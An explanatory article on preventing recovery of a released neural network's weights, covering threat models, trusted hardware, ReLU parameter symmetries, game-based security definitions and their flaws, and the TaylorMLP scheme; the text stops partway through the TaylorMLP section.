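# Preventing model weight recovery: keeping a released model's original parameters hidden

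## What is hidden when a model is released, and from whom

Preventing model weight recovery means letting other people run a neural network on machines they control without letting them learn its weights, or parameters, which are the numbers that make it work. The owner is the party that trained the network and wants to keep its weights secret. The adversary is anyone who tries to compute them, often a customer who has the released model on their own machine and as much time as they like.

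### Weights, layers and inference

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers x, multiplies it by a matrix W, adds a second list b (the biases), and passes every entry of the result through a fixed function σ, the activation. The layer's output is h = σ(Wx + b). Training sets the entries of W and b, which together are the weights. The designers choose the architecture, which consists of the number of layers, their sizes and σ.

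Suppose a layer has a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, −1), and biases (1, 0). Given the input (3, 1), it computes (6, −1) before applying its activation. ReLU, a common activation, keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, so the layer's output is (6, 0). Each row of the matrix holds one neuron's incoming weights, and the matching column of the next layer's matrix holds that neuron's outgoing weights. Without an activation between them, two layers could be replaced by a single layer.

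Inference means running a trained network on an input. In a large language model, this involves arithmetic with a very large number of weights, such as the 175 billion in GPT-3, a 2020 model. Inference makes weights hard to hide, because a machine that multiplies by a weight matrix W must hold either W or something that gives the same result.

Fine-tuning continues the training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples to fit it to a task. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each new version is as large as the original. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed low-rank adaptation, which trains far fewer weights. It freezes a pretrained matrix W₀ with d rows and k columns and trains two thin matrices, B (d by r) and A (r by k), so that the layer computes W₀x + BAx. The rank r can be tiny. A square matrix of side 12,288, the size in GPT-3, has about 151 million weights,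 while the two thin matrices at rank 2 have 49,152 in total. With rank 4 and updates to only two kinds of matrix in each layer, the task-specific file for GPT-3 shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes.

After training, the owner can add the update to the original matrix, W = W₀ + BA, and release only W, which runs as fast as the original. *BaLoRA* (2026), a recent variant, does the same. Anyone who has W and either W₀ or BA can recover the other by subtraction. Many owners start from a public base model, a pretrained model that anyone can download. The adversary can then get W₀ too, so the update is the owner's only secret.

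### The choice between an API and open weights

An owner who wants others to use a model usually picks one of two routes. One is to offer it through an API (application programming interface). Users send inputs over a network, and the owner's servers run the model and send back answers, so the weights stay on those servers. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provable (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes*, point out a drawback, which is that users have to hand their private data to the service. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, add that the owner can filter inputs, alter outputs or swap the model without the users' consent, and that users cannot verify what the model does.

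With open weights, control passes permanently from a model's owner to its users. A hospital, for example, can run a diagnostic model on its patients' records without sending them anywhere, and the owner cannot later change the hospital's copy. According to *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a policy report on open-weight AI, nobody can recall a model after its release, and users can get around its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning.

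Owners want to keep weights hidden partly because they are expensive to produce. Yang and colleagues say that training often costs millions of dollars, and Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that the search for a good architecture and good training settings often costs more than the final training run. Someone who steals the weights benefits from both. Owners also want to control who pays to use the model, how much they run it, and for what. Another concern is that strangers could fine-tune the model, since Yang and colleagues note that a small amount of poisoned training data can remove its safety behaviour. A copy of the weights also helps anyone who wants to attack the same model elsewhere, because they can search offline for inputs that fool it.

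A weight release scheme tries to combine the advantages of each route. The owner transforms the original weights into another form and releases it with a way to run it, hoping that users can compute the model's outputs but not recover the original weights. Some cryptographic protocols hide both the weights and the user's input, such as those based on homomorphic encryption, which computes on encrypted data. Yang and colleagues judged in 2025 that these protocols take orders of magnitude more time and resources than ordinary inference, too much for real-time use of large language models. Most practical schemes therefore offer weaker guarantees or rely on special hardware.

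An owner can watermark a model by planting a hidden signal in its weights or outputs, then use that signal later to show that a suspicious copy came from the original. Anyone who holds the watermarked model can still read and use all its weights. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of AI models that run on phones, therefore treats watermarking as a means of accountability after theft, when the protections meant to prevent it have failed. Hiding weights is one of those protections.

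### Trusted hardware and remote attestation

Encryption alone protects a model file on a disk or in transit, but not the weights during inference, because an ordinary processor has to decrypt them before it can multiply by them. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is an isolated region of a processor that runs code on data the machine's own operating system cannot read. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), published by an industry body called the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a TEE as providing some level of assurance that unauthorised parties cannot view the data in use inside it, alter that data, or alter the code. Those parties can include the system's administrators and even the owner of the hardware, from whom a model owner needs to hide the weights. Keeping the code secret is optional, so a TEE may hide a model's weights but not its architecture.

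Remote attestation lets a model owner check from a distance that a device has a real trusted execution environment (TEE) and not a program that imitates one. In *RFC 9334*, an Internet Engineering Task Force architecture document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, the device (the attester) produces evidence about its own hardware and software, a verifier appraises that evidence, and a relying party acts on the result. One of the document's use cases is a manufacturer that wants to hide a machine learning model from the customers who buy its devices. The manufacturer ships the model encrypted and releases the key only after the device's TEE has passed attestation.

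The guarantee has serious limits for this use. The Confidential Computing Consortium disclaims "absolute security" and aims only to make attacks not worth their cost. It leaves out of scope long, invasive physical attacks such as chip scraping, which a customer who has the device is well placed to try. It also warns of side channels, in which secrets leak through power use or timing. In its example, a chip does an extra addition for every 1 in a secret number and none for a 0, so an observer can work out the number from the chip's power use.

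### What the adversary may hold

How hard recovery is depends first on what the adversary can see. The table runs roughly from least to most.

| What the adversary holds | How it comes about | What the owner still hopes to hide |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | The model sits behind an API | Everything except behaviour |
| A transformed copy of the weights | The owner publishes a disguised file | The original weights |
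| Several releases of related models | The owner publishes updates or fine-tuned versions | The original weights, or a base that the versions share |
| Traffic between a TEE and an ordinary processor | The owner splits the model on the customer's device | The weights in the TEE and the secrets that disguise the rest |
| Plain weights in memory | The device decrypts the model to run it | Nothing |

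With answers-only, or black-box, access, some services return only a label, others a probability for every label, and others the raw scores used to compute those probabilities. An adversary generally learns more from the richer outputs. Researchers have recovered the weights of some small networks from answers alone, so black-box access does not guarantee that the weights stay hidden.

From the second row on, the adversary has white-box access to whatever the owner released. Cheng and colleagues define this as complete visibility into the weights, the architecture and the flow of the computation. The adversary can also get the model's outputs, since anyone with a working copy can query it without limit. A simple lock, such as a program that checks for a permission code before running an ordinary model, fails because the adversary can find the check and delete it.

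Releasing several versions fine-tuned from the same hidden base is worse for the owner than releasing one, because each further version gives the adversary another equation involving the shared weights W₀. The traffic row exists because owners often run the heavy arithmetic on a fast ordinary processor and keep only selected layers or weights in the TEE. The adversary then reads both the part outside the TEE and every number that crosses the boundary. How much this adds depends on the disguise, so the order of the middle rows is only approximate.

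The last row shows what usually happens to an encrypted model that runs outside protected hardware. Huang and colleagues describe several tools that wait for a phone app to decrypt its model and then copy it out of memory. They also note that watching a program run is practical on the adversary's own device and much harder on somebody else's. This makes the weights easier to get for a customer who runs the model on their own device.

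### Four things an adversary may want

The most ambitious goal is to recover the exact weights, up to a small stated error. The next is to recover functionally equivalent weights, which may be different numbers but give the same output on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues call this the hardest goal achievable using only input-output pairs. They also prove that success can be hard to confirm, because deciding whether two networks with known weights are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, meaning that no known method does it quickly in every case.

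A third goal is a surrogate model, which performs about as well as the original without matching its weights. Attackers usually build one by training a new network on the original's answers. Jagielski and colleagues distinguish between accuracy, which is how often the surrogate is right, and fidelity, which is how often it agrees with the original, including when the original is wrong. A thief who wants a free product cares about accuracy, while someone who plans to fool the original with crafted inputs cares about fidelity, because inputs that fool a faithful copy are more likely to fool the original too.

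The fourth goal is to run the released model with less computation, which doesn't require stealing the weights. Some owners deliberately make the released version slow, so that a free copy is good enough to try but too slow for heavy use. Yang and colleagues report that TaylorMLP, a release scheme for language models, typically slows inference by up to eight times. An adversary who can run the released version at full speed has defeated the scheme without recovering any original weights. Even quantization, the routine practice of storing numbers with fewer bits, can therefore count as an attack.

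A scheme can stop an adversary from achieving one of these goals but not another, so calling a model "protected" means little until the scheme's designers name the goal. Judging a scheme by whether it hides the exact weights is particularly misleading when the adversary sees only the model's answers.

### Why behaviour never fixes the exact weights

Suppose a network with one input and one hidden neuron computes 3·ReLU(2x − 1), and a second computes 6·ReLU(x − 0.5). Both give zero for x below 0.5 and 6x − 3 above it, so no test of their behaviour can distinguish them, although all three of their parameters differ. The graph has a bend at 0.5 and a slope of 6 after the bend, and those two values are not enough to determine three parameters. For every positive c, (3/c)·ReLU(c(2x − 1)) is the same function, so the original parameters are one of infinitely many equivalent sets.

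This rescaling works because ReLU(cz) = c·ReLU(z) for any positive c. In a larger network, one can multiply a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by c and divide its outgoing weights by c without changing the network's output. The factor c can be chosen separately for each hidden neuron. The output layer has no such factor because, according to *Beyond Scalar Probes* (2026), no later layer can compensate.

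Reordering is a second source of copies. The position of a neuron within its layer is arbitrary. Swap two rows of one matrix, with their biases, and the matching two columns of the next, and the sum that reaches the next layer has the same terms in another order. A layer with n hidden neurons therefore has up to n! equivalent arrangements (fewer if some neurons are identical): 6 for three neurons, 3,628,800 for ten. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, write both operations in one line of matrix algebra. With D a diagonal matrix of positive factors and P a matrix that permutes entries,

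W₂D⁻¹ · ReLU(DW₁x + Db₁) = W₂ · ReLU(W₁x + b₁),

and the same identity holds with P in place of D and its transpose in place of D⁻¹. Reordering works for any activation that acts on each entry separately. Rescaling needs the special property of ReLU and fails for smooth activations such as the sigmoid.

Deng and colleagues also prove that, for ReLU networks, these two operations and their combinations are the only ones in a broad, well-behaved class that preserve the function whatever the weights are. Particular networks can have additional equivalents, and *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) demonstrates that a non-negligible share of ReLU networks do. Equivalent networks are also easy to make if neurons can be added. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) describes inserting a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero, or duplicating a neuron and halving the outgoing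 weights of both copies.

An adversary who sees only a model's answers can at best find the family of equivalent networks that includes the original. Any network in that family works equally well for running the model. The choice matters slightly more for fine-tuning, because extreme rescaling can make the loss landscape around a solution arbitrarily steep without changing the function, as Deng and colleagues note from earlier work. But an adversary who has the weights can see uneven scales and correct them.

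Keeping the exact original parameters secret can do little to protect the owner. If someone shuffled the neurons in every layer of a model and published the result, the original order would stay secret because nothing in the file records it, but they would still have given away the whole model. Researchers who extract weights from a model's behaviour therefore count an attack as complete when it recovers the original weights up to reordering and rescaling.

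## Weight recovery defined as a game

To check whether a release scheme is secure, we need to define what the adversary receives and what counts as success. Yang and colleagues defined both in June 2025, using a standard method from cryptography. They describe each kind of attack as a game, a short randomised procedure in which the owner sets up a model, the adversary receives certain parts of it, and the outcome is 1 if the adversary succeeds and 0 otherwise. A scheme is secure against that attack if no adversary with realistic computing power wins with more than negligible probability.

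### Five algorithms and a test of sameness

In this framework a weight release scheme consists of five algorithms, all of which may use random numbers.

- Train takes a dataset D and produces the original weights W.
- Run takes W and an input x and computes the original model's output y.
- KGen generates two keys, a secret key sk for the owner and a public key pk for the users.
- Release takes sk and W and produces the released weights W′.
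- Run′ takes pk, W′ and x and computes the released model's output y′.

Many schemes have no keys, in which case sk and pk are both empty. One example is TaylorMLP, which replaces some of a language model's weights with the coefficients of a series.

Cryptographers normally give KGen a security parameter, such as a key length, which they can raise to make attacks harder. Yang and colleagues leave it out because the scheme usually fixes it implicitly, for instance through the size of the model. They do not discuss the problem this creates for the term "negligible", which in cryptography describes how fast a probability shrinks as the security parameter grows. A particular released model has only one size, so its owner has to name an actual probability, say one in a billion, and decide whether that is small enough.

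The framework also needs a way to compare two sets of weights, or two outputs, while tolerating small numerical differences. Same(a, b) holds when the distance Dist(a, b) is at most a threshold δ. For weights, the paper suggests a matrix norm as the distance and 10⁻³ as a possible threshold. For example, the layer from the previous section has a weight matrix with rows (1, 2) and (0, −1). A copy with 2.0004 in place of 2 is 0.0004 away, so it counts as the same. A copy with the two rows swapped is √20 ≈ 4.47 away, so it does not, even if it comes from a functionally equivalent network.

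Correctness requires that the released model still works. The owner trains W, releases W′, picks a random input x, and compares Run(W, x) with Run′(pk, W′, x). The scheme is correct if the two outputs agree within the threshold with probability 1. Language models usually sample their words at random, so two runs of the same model can produce different text. The definition therefore makes sense only if the output y is the model's probabilities for the next word, or if both runs use the same random choices.

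### The weight-recovery game

The game for weight recovery has five lines.

1. The owner trains W on D.
2. The owner generates pk and sk.
3. The owner computes W′ from sk and W.
4. The adversary receives pk and W′ and produces a guess W*.
5. The adversary wins if Same(W*, W) holds.

The adversary's advantage is its probability of winning. A scheme is (D, ε)-weight-recovery-secure if every efficient adversary has an advantage of at most ε, where ε is negligible. An owner who publishes W unchanged gives the adversary an advantage of 1, since the adversary can win by copying W′.

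The adversary doesn't receive sk or the training data D. Yang and colleagues suggest that exact recovery is intuitively infeasible, even with unlimited computing power, because training is random and the adversary cannot repeat it without D. But this argument only covers an adversary who tries to retrain the model. If W can be calculated from W′, as in Yang and colleagues' own break of TaylorMLP, the randomness of training doesn't protect the owner. Real adversaries may also have information that the game leaves out, such as a public base model or the traffic between a TEE and an ordinary processor, and a proof of security in this game would not cover them.

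The paper mentions a stronger variant in which the adversary can call Release(sk, W) several times. Suppose Release adds a small random error to each weight, too small to affect the outputs noticeably but large enough to fail the Same test. One copy is not enough to win, but averaging 100 copies reduces the error about tenfold. If Release uses no randomness, every call returns the same W′, so extra calls reveal nothing new. Every call uses the same model W, so the variant does not cover an owner who publishes several different models fine-tuned from the same hidden base.

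### Preventing fast inference and hiding which model is inside

The efficient-inference game covers an adversary who wants the original model's speed, not its weights. After computing W′, the owner picks a random input x and computes y′ = Run′(pk, W′, x) the slow way. The adversary receives pk, W′ and x, and wins by producing y′ within the threshold.

The adversary must do so on a budget t that is smaller than the amount of computation Run′ uses on x. Without a budget, the adversary could win by running Run′. Yang and colleagues also want to exclude distillation, in which the adversary trains a faster model to imitate the released one. Read literally, though, the budget makes the property fragile, because anyone who removes one wasted multiplication from Run′ wins. An owner can avoid this by choosing a smaller t, such as half the computation of Run′, but the claim is then only that nobody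 can run the model at twice the released speed.

The other game adapts a test of encryption methods that cryptographers have used since work by Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali in the 1980s. The test is whether an adversary who knows two messages can tell which one a ciphertext contains. Here, the owner flips a coin b, generates the keys, and trains two sets of weights, W₀ and W₁, on the same data, ensuring that they differ by more than the threshold. The owner then releases W_b as W′. The adversary receives pk, W₀, W₁ and W′ and must guess b.

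A blind guess is right half the time, so the advantage here is 2|Pr[win] − ½|, which is 0 for blind guessing and 1 for an adversary who is always right. A scheme is weight-indistinguishability-secure if this advantage is negligible for every efficient adversary whose resource use is at most t. The definition is meant to ensure that W′ leaks nothing about the original weights, since an adversary who already has both candidates needs only a trace of information to tell them apart.

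### How the properties relate

Yang and colleagues prove that each of these two properties implies weight-recovery security. Their proofs are reductions, which turn any successful attack on weight recovery into a successful attack in the game for that property.

For efficient inference, let A be an adversary who recovers weights. A second adversary, B, runs A on W′, obtains W, and computes Run(W, x). By correctness, the result matches the slow answer. B's total cost is that of A plus one ordinary run, and the proof assumes that this is far less than the cost of one slow run. B then stays within budget and wins whenever A does, so

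Adv^WRec(A) ≤ Adv^EffiInf(B).

The proof assumes that the recovered weights equal W. If they are only close to W, the proof also requires that small changes in the weights cause only small changes in the outputs.

For indistinguishability, B again runs A on W′, then answers 0 if the recovered weights match W₀ and 1 otherwise. Suppose A succeeds 30% of the time and produces nonsense the rest of the time. B is right 30% of the time when b is 0, and always right when b is 1, because neither W₁ nor nonsense matches W₀. On average B is right 65% of the time, an advantage of 2 × (0.65 − 0.5) = 0.3, the same as A's.

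The published inequality, Adv^WRec(A) ≤ Adv^W-IND(B), needs a small correction. If A has advantage p, and produces weights that match W₀ with probability q when the owner released W₁, then B's advantage is p − q rather than p. For large networks trained from separate random starting points, q should be tiny.

### A scheme that passes and protects nothing

Suppose a model has one hidden layer with ten neurons, and Release only shuffles them, so that Run′ is the same program as Run. If the neurons' weights differ by more than the threshold, every order except the original fails the Same test, so the adversary must guess the original order to win the weight-recovery game. If all 10! orders are equally likely, even an adversary with unlimited computing power has a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of winning. For 20 neurons the chance is about 1 in 2.4 × 10¹⁸, and it shrinks faster than exponentially as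 the layer grows.

This shuffle therefore meets the literal definition of weight-recovery security, even though it reveals the whole model. The example is not in the paper, but it follows directly from the paper's definitions.

The original order of a layer's neurons is nearly impossible to guess after ordinary training. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) explains why. Standard methods draw the starting weights of all the neurons in a layer from the same distribution, and standard training algorithms update each neuron without regard to its position. Shuffling the neurons before training therefore gives the same final network as shuffling them afterwards, so a trained network is exactly as likely as any shuffled copy of it. A training method that set each neuron's learning rate by its position would break this symmetry.

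An adversary with a related model can do much better than guess. Zhu and colleagues measure how similar each neuron in one model is to each neuron in another, then find the pairing with the best overall match. When one model is a fine-tuned version of the other, the matching tends to pair each neuron with the one in the same position. With tests of this kind, they correctly identified all 69 related pairs among the 210 possible pairs of 21 models with the same architecture. These included pairs with a model trained on 750 billion more tokens (words or pieces of words) than its base. An owner who started from a public base model and shuffled its neurons would probably fail to hide even their order, because the same matching should pair each shuffled neuron with its counterpart in the base.

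Yang and colleagues themselves call weight-recovery security "too weak to be practically useful for modeling real-world security". They consider it useful mainly for proving schemes insecure, since a scheme lacks even minimal security if an efficient adversary can win this game. Cryptographers reached a similar view of block ciphers, which scramble fixed-length blocks of data under a secret key. According to the cryptography course slides *Pseudo-Random Functions*, a cipher can resist key recovery and still be unsafe in ordinary use. In the extreme case, a "cipher" that ignores its key and outputs the message unchanged hides the key perfectly.

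A better game would accept functionally equivalent weights as a win. Lecture slides by Bellare draw a similar distinction between recovering the target key and recovering any consistent key, meaning any key that turns the known inputs into the known outputs. The weight-recovery game corresponds to the target-key version. If Same ignored reordering and rescaling, the adversary could always beat the shuffle by submitting W′. Checking for every kind of equivalence would be harder, given Jagielski and colleagues' NP-hardness result, but checking for these two would be enough to rule out the shuffle.

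### Spreading the cost of an attack

The reduction from efficient inference works only if recovering the weights and running the model once together take far less computation than one slow run. But an adversary needs to recover the weights only once and can then use them for years, so it makes little sense to count all the computation spent on recovery toward the first answer.

Yang and colleagues conclude from their attack on TaylorMLP that it fails the efficient-inference property too, but that depends on what counts as a run. Their attack took 318.6 seconds on Llama-2-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. *Taylor Unswift* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2024), which introduced TaylorMLP, reports times per token of 0.031 for the original Llama-3-8B and 0.324 for a protected version, presumably in seconds. If a run means generating one token, the attack takes as long as about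 980 runs of the protected model, and the reduction doesn't apply. If a run means generating an answer of 2,000 tokens, the attack plus one run of the original model takes about 381 seconds, against 648 for one run of the protected model. The adversary is then within budget, though hardly "far" below it. This comparison is rough because the timings come from different models and probably different hardware.

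Counting many runs removes this dependence on what a run is. Let C_A be the cost of the attack, C the cost of an ordinary run and C′ the cost of a slow run. Over k runs, the adversary spends C_A + kC instead of kC′, and comes out ahead once

k > C_A / (C′ − C).

With the figures above, that happens after about 1,090 tokens, or perhaps 800 words. For a million tokens, the protected model would take 90 hours, while the attack followed by ordinary inference would take under 9. So Yang and colleagues are right that the attack defeats the slowdown in practice, but their reduction as written doesn't prove it.

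One could repair the game by having the owner pick k inputs and giving the adversary a total computation budget below that of k slow runs. If k is large enough, weight recovery then leads to efficient inference. This change also allows distillation again, because an adversary can spread the computation for training an imitation over many runs too. If the imitation is accurate enough to pass the Same test, no slowdown can last forever, so the owner has to state how much use it should last for.

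### Why correct answers give the game away

The indistinguishability game has a more serious defect, which Yang and colleagues do not mention. The adversary has both candidates and a working copy of one of them, so if the candidates compute different functions, the adversary can tell which one was released by running the copy, however elaborate the disguise. Suppose W₀ computes 2·ReLU(x) and W₁ computes 3·ReLU(x). On the input 1, W₀ gives 2 and W₁ gives 3, so running the released model on 1 identifies the original.

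The same attack works against every correct scheme if the two candidates differ enough on some input that the adversary can find:

1. The adversary finds an input x on which the outputs of W₀ and W₁ lie more than 2δ apart.
2. The adversary computes y′ = Run′(pk, W′, x).
3. By correctness, y′ lies within δ of the output of W_b. It cannot also lie within δ of the other output, because the two outputs would then be at most 2δ apart.
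4. The adversary names the candidate whose output is closer to y′ and is always right, for an advantage of 1.

Finding a suitable input is usually easy. Even if the candidates differ by enough on only 5% of inputs, a random sample of 100 inputs has a 99.4% chance of including at least one of those inputs. Such differences are likely in the game because the owner trains the candidates separately. Zhu and colleagues trained two language models on the same data with the same method, changing only the starting weights and the order of the data, and still measured a difference in their next-word probabilities.

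One could try to block the attack by setting the budget t below what a single run of the released model requires. The property would then cover only adversaries who cannot run the model once, although every customer can. Without such a restriction, indistinguishability implies weight-recovery security, but no correct scheme can satisfy indistinguishability, so the implication doesn't help an owner whose scheme is correct. For the same reason, failing this test is not evidence of a flaw specific to TaylorMLP.

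The game fails because it copies a definition made for ordinary encryption, where the adversary cannot compute anything useful from the ciphertext. A released model is closer to functional encryption, in which a key lets its holder learn one specific function of the encrypted data and nothing else. Definitions in that field usually let the adversary choose only pairs of messages for which each of the adversary's keys gives the same result on both. Even then, the definition must be chosen carefully. Boneh, Sahai and Waters found in *Functional Encryption* that a natural game-based definition is inadequate for some functions.

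The corresponding repair would require W₀ and W₁ to give the same output on every input, as definitions of indistinguishability obfuscation do for programs. This stops the attack, but shuffling the weights can again pass the test. If W₀ and W₁ are reorderings of each other, a random reordering of one is indistinguishable from a random reordering of the other, and the adversary can only guess. Because any correct release provides the function itself, the repaired game can test only whether the owner has hidden which of several equivalent sets of weights they started from.

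### Secret changes of coordinates

An owner who accepts that users will have the function may still want to make the model hard to modify. *Secret Coordinates* (Choi, 2026), a student report for an MIT course, proposes doing this with reordering and similar symmetries. The owner uses a secret key to choose one of the model's many equivalent forms and publishes that form. Someone with the key can convert the weights back, make a simple edit, and convert them again, while everyone else has to edit the published weights as they are.

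The report defines its own game, in which an adversary receives the published weights and an editing task. The adversary may use only edits from a stated family, such as rescaling individual neurons, up to a stated limit on effort, and wins if the edited model scores high enough on the task. The measure of protection is the least effort a successful edit requires without the key divided by the least effort it requires with the key. Because the game restricts which edits are allowed, any claim of protection applies only to the named family.

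Choi's main theorem concerns a network with two layers and no activation between them, which computes BAx. The owner picks a random rotation R (possibly with a reflection) and publishes RA and BRᵀ. The product is still BA because RᵀR is the identity. If the useful edit multiplies each hidden feature by its own factor, someone with the key R can write it as a diagonal matrix D. In the published coordinates, the same edit is RDRᵀ, which generally has nonzero entries everywhere. An adversary who only rescales individual features can reproduce only the diagonal of that matrix.

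Suppose there are two features, and the edit raises one and lowers the other by the same amount, so that D has 1 and −1 on its diagonal. With no rotation, the adversary captures the whole edit. After a rotation of 45 degrees, the edit becomes a matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), and the adversary captures none of it. Averaged over random rotations, the adversary captures half of the edit, measured by squared size. For d features, the theorem gives an average share of 2/(d + 2), or about 0.05% when d is 4,096. The theorem applies to edits whose diagonal entries sum to zero, because multiplying every feature by the same factor gives the same matrix in any coordinates.

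The method is limited because a change of coordinates never changes the rank of an update; in Choi's words, secret coordinates "break locality, not rank". Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) can therefore represent the hidden edit once the LoRA rank is high enough. An edit to 8 of 4,096 features takes 8 numbers with the key. Without the key, a rank-8 update can express the same edit with about 65,000 numbers, which is a small file for a language model.

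Plain reordering is weaker still, although the report doesn't single it out. It only moves the entries of a diagonal matrix to other places on the diagonal, so an adversary who rescales individual neurons can make the edit as easily as before. Positive rescaling leaves a diagonal edit unchanged. Reordering and positive rescaling are the only symmetries that Deng and colleagues found to hold for ReLU networks in general, so the theorem's random rotations can't be used there. Reordering does obstruct any operation that relies on matching positions, such as averaging the weights of two related models or adding an update made for the original ordering. An adversary can remove that obstacle by aligning the neurons with those of a public reference model, which Choi lists among the attacks.

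The owner of a language model can apply some rotations without changing the model's function. Attention layers relate the words of a text to one another through parallel units called heads, and the owner can change coordinates inside a head and cancel the change in a neighbouring matrix. Choi predicts that if an owner could thoroughly mix H equal heads, an adversary limited to editing within heads would capture only about 1/H of a typical edit. Choi also cautions against arbitrary mixing across heads, because different heads generally attend to different things and the function might change. The calculations use linear models and randomly sampled rotations, and Choi leaves real transformer components to future work.

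Stretching the coordinates unevenly instead of rotating them can make training slow or unstable for an adversary who uses standard settings. The adversary can still make the edit, and rescaling the weights or tuning the training procedure can remove much of the difficulty. Someone without the key can also still use full fine-tuning, distillation and prompt-based attacks.

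## Weights released as Taylor coefficients (TaylorMLP)

TaylorMLP, which Wang and colleagues presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024, replaces some of a language model's weights with polynomial coefficients. The released model gives nearly the same answers as the original but runs several times more slowly. TaylorMLP's designers wanted people to try the model for free on their private data and ask the owner for the original weights if they needed full speed. The owner could then require a contract. This plan works only if users cannot compute the original weights from the released model, but in 2025 Yang and colleagues showed that users can do so within minutes on an ordinary processor.

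### From weights to coefficients

Most large language models are transformers, which are stacks of similar blocks. Each block has an attention layer and a small two-layer network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The MLP multiplies its input x by a matrix V to get z = Vx, adds biases b, applies an activation, multiplies by a second matrix W, and adds biases c. Its i-th output is

y_i = Σ_j W_ij · Act(z_j + b_j) + c_i,

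where j runs over the hidden neurons. TaylorMLP hides W, b and c. The owner releases V unchanged, along with all the attention weights.

The activation is a smooth function, usually GELU or SiLU, where SiLU(x) = x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). A Taylor series approximates a smooth function near a chosen point by a polynomial that matches the function's value, slope, curvature and higher derivatives there. The owner picks an expansion point z0_j for each hidden neuron and replaces Act(z_j + b_j) with such a polynomial in (z_j − z0_j). Multiplying each term by W_ij gives the coefficients

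Θ_n = W · Act⁽ⁿ⁾(z0 + b) / n!,

one for each weight and each order n from 0 to N. Here Act⁽ⁿ⁾ is the n-th derivative, and the bias c goes into the order-0 term. The owner publishes V, z0 and all the Θs.

A user runs the layer in four steps:

1. Compute z = Vx.
2. Subtract z0.
3. Raise each difference to the powers 0 to N.
4. Multiply each list of powers by the matching Θ_n and add the results.

For a single weight W = 0.5, with SiLU and z0 + b = 1, the first four coefficients are 0.3655, 0.4638, 0.0756 and −0.0257. If z is 0.5 above z0, the original layer would compute 0.5 · SiLU(1.5) = 0.6132. The series gives 0.3655 with one term, 0.5974 with two, 0.6163 with three and 0.6131 with four. The user gets a result close to the original output from a file that does not contain the value of W.

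Llama and Mistral models also multiply each activated number by a second number computed from the input. The paper's equations omit this step, which doesn't change the coefficients.

### Which neurons the scheme can protect

The approximation is most accurate near the expansion point, z0, so Wang and colleagues ran each model on the Pile, a large text collection. They recorded the smallest and largest z for every hidden neuron and set z0 halfway between them.

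The TaylorMLP paper also argues that the series converges to the exact output for every input as the number of terms grows. This is true for GELU but false for SiLU, the activation in Llama and Mistral models. SiLU becomes infinite at the imaginary numbers ±πi, so a series around a real point a converges only for inputs within √(a² + π²) of a. For a = 1, that distance is about 3.3. Beyond it, adding terms eventually makes the result worse.

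In practice the scheme protects only the neurons whose z varies least, which avoids much of this problem. Wang and colleagues protected as many as they could without losing accuracy: 10,000 of the 14,336 hidden neurons per block in Llama-3-8B, 8,000 of 14,336 in Mistral-7B, and 2,560 of 10,240 in Microsoft's smaller Phi-2. Each protected neuron in Llama-3-8B has 4,096 outgoing weights, and the model has 32 blocks, so the scheme hides 1.31 billion weights, about a sixth of the model. It hides 1.05 billion in Mistral-7B and 210 million in Phi-2. It also makes the released file larger, because at order 8 each protected weight is replaced by nine coefficients. For Llama-3-8B, that means 11.8 billion numbers in place of 1.31 billion.

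### Deliberate slowing

Each extra order adds another large multiplication, and the designers treat the resulting delay as a protection in itself. They timed the models on Nvidia A100 processors and tested them on four question-answering benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy and the time per token relative to the original model.

| Order N | Llama-3-8B accuracy | Llama-3-8B time | Mistral-7B accuracy | Mistral-7B time |
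|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 44.0% | 1 | 46.1% | 1 |
| 0 | 20.7% | 1.16 | 20.0% | 1.20 |
| 2 | 43.4% | 2.19 | 44.8% | 2.33 |
| 4 | 44.0% | 4.32 | 45.2% | 4.00 |
| 6 | 44.1% | 7.35 | 45.7% | 6.17 |
| 8 | 44.1% | 10.45 | 46.0% | 8.73 |

At order 0, a protected neuron's term does not depend on z. Llama-3-8B then scores 25.2% on MMLU, no better than guessing on a test with four options per question. Wang and colleagues consider order 4 sufficient for Llama-3-8B and order 8 for the other two models. At order 8, Phi-2 scores 38.6%, compared with 38.8% originally, and takes 3.87 times as long.

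On a set of reading questions, the word overlap between the released model's answers and the original's (ROUGE-1, where 1 is a perfect match) reached about 0.9 at order 8. The TaylorMLP paper therefore overstates its results when it describes the released model's text as precisely matching the original's.

A bigger problem for the owner is that the user decides how many terms to compute. Running the model at order 8 also requires the coefficients for orders 0 to 7, so the user has them all and can leave out the later ones. With Llama-3-8B, stopping at order 2 lowers average accuracy by 0.6 percentage points and cuts the slowdown from 10.45 times to 2.19 times. The loss is more noticeable in free text. In one example, the order-2 model answered correctly but needlessly repeated the questions. Still, the owner can enforce only the slowdown at the lowest order whose quality the user will accept.

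More hardware may reduce the delay too. In *Do Not Merge My Model! Safeguarding Open-Source LLMs Against Unauthorized Model Merging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) reuse TaylorMLP's coefficients in their own scheme and argue that a machine can compute the orders in parallel, with little or no increase in running time. They present this as an advantage because they don't want their protected models to be slow. But if they are right, a customer with enough hardware could avoid much of the delay that an owner relies on, without attacking anything.

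### The original evidence that the weights were safe

Wang and colleagues claimed that nobody could feasibly rebuild the weights from the coefficients. To test this, they simulated an unauthorised user in two experiments. Both began with random values for the protected weights and the original values for the public ones.

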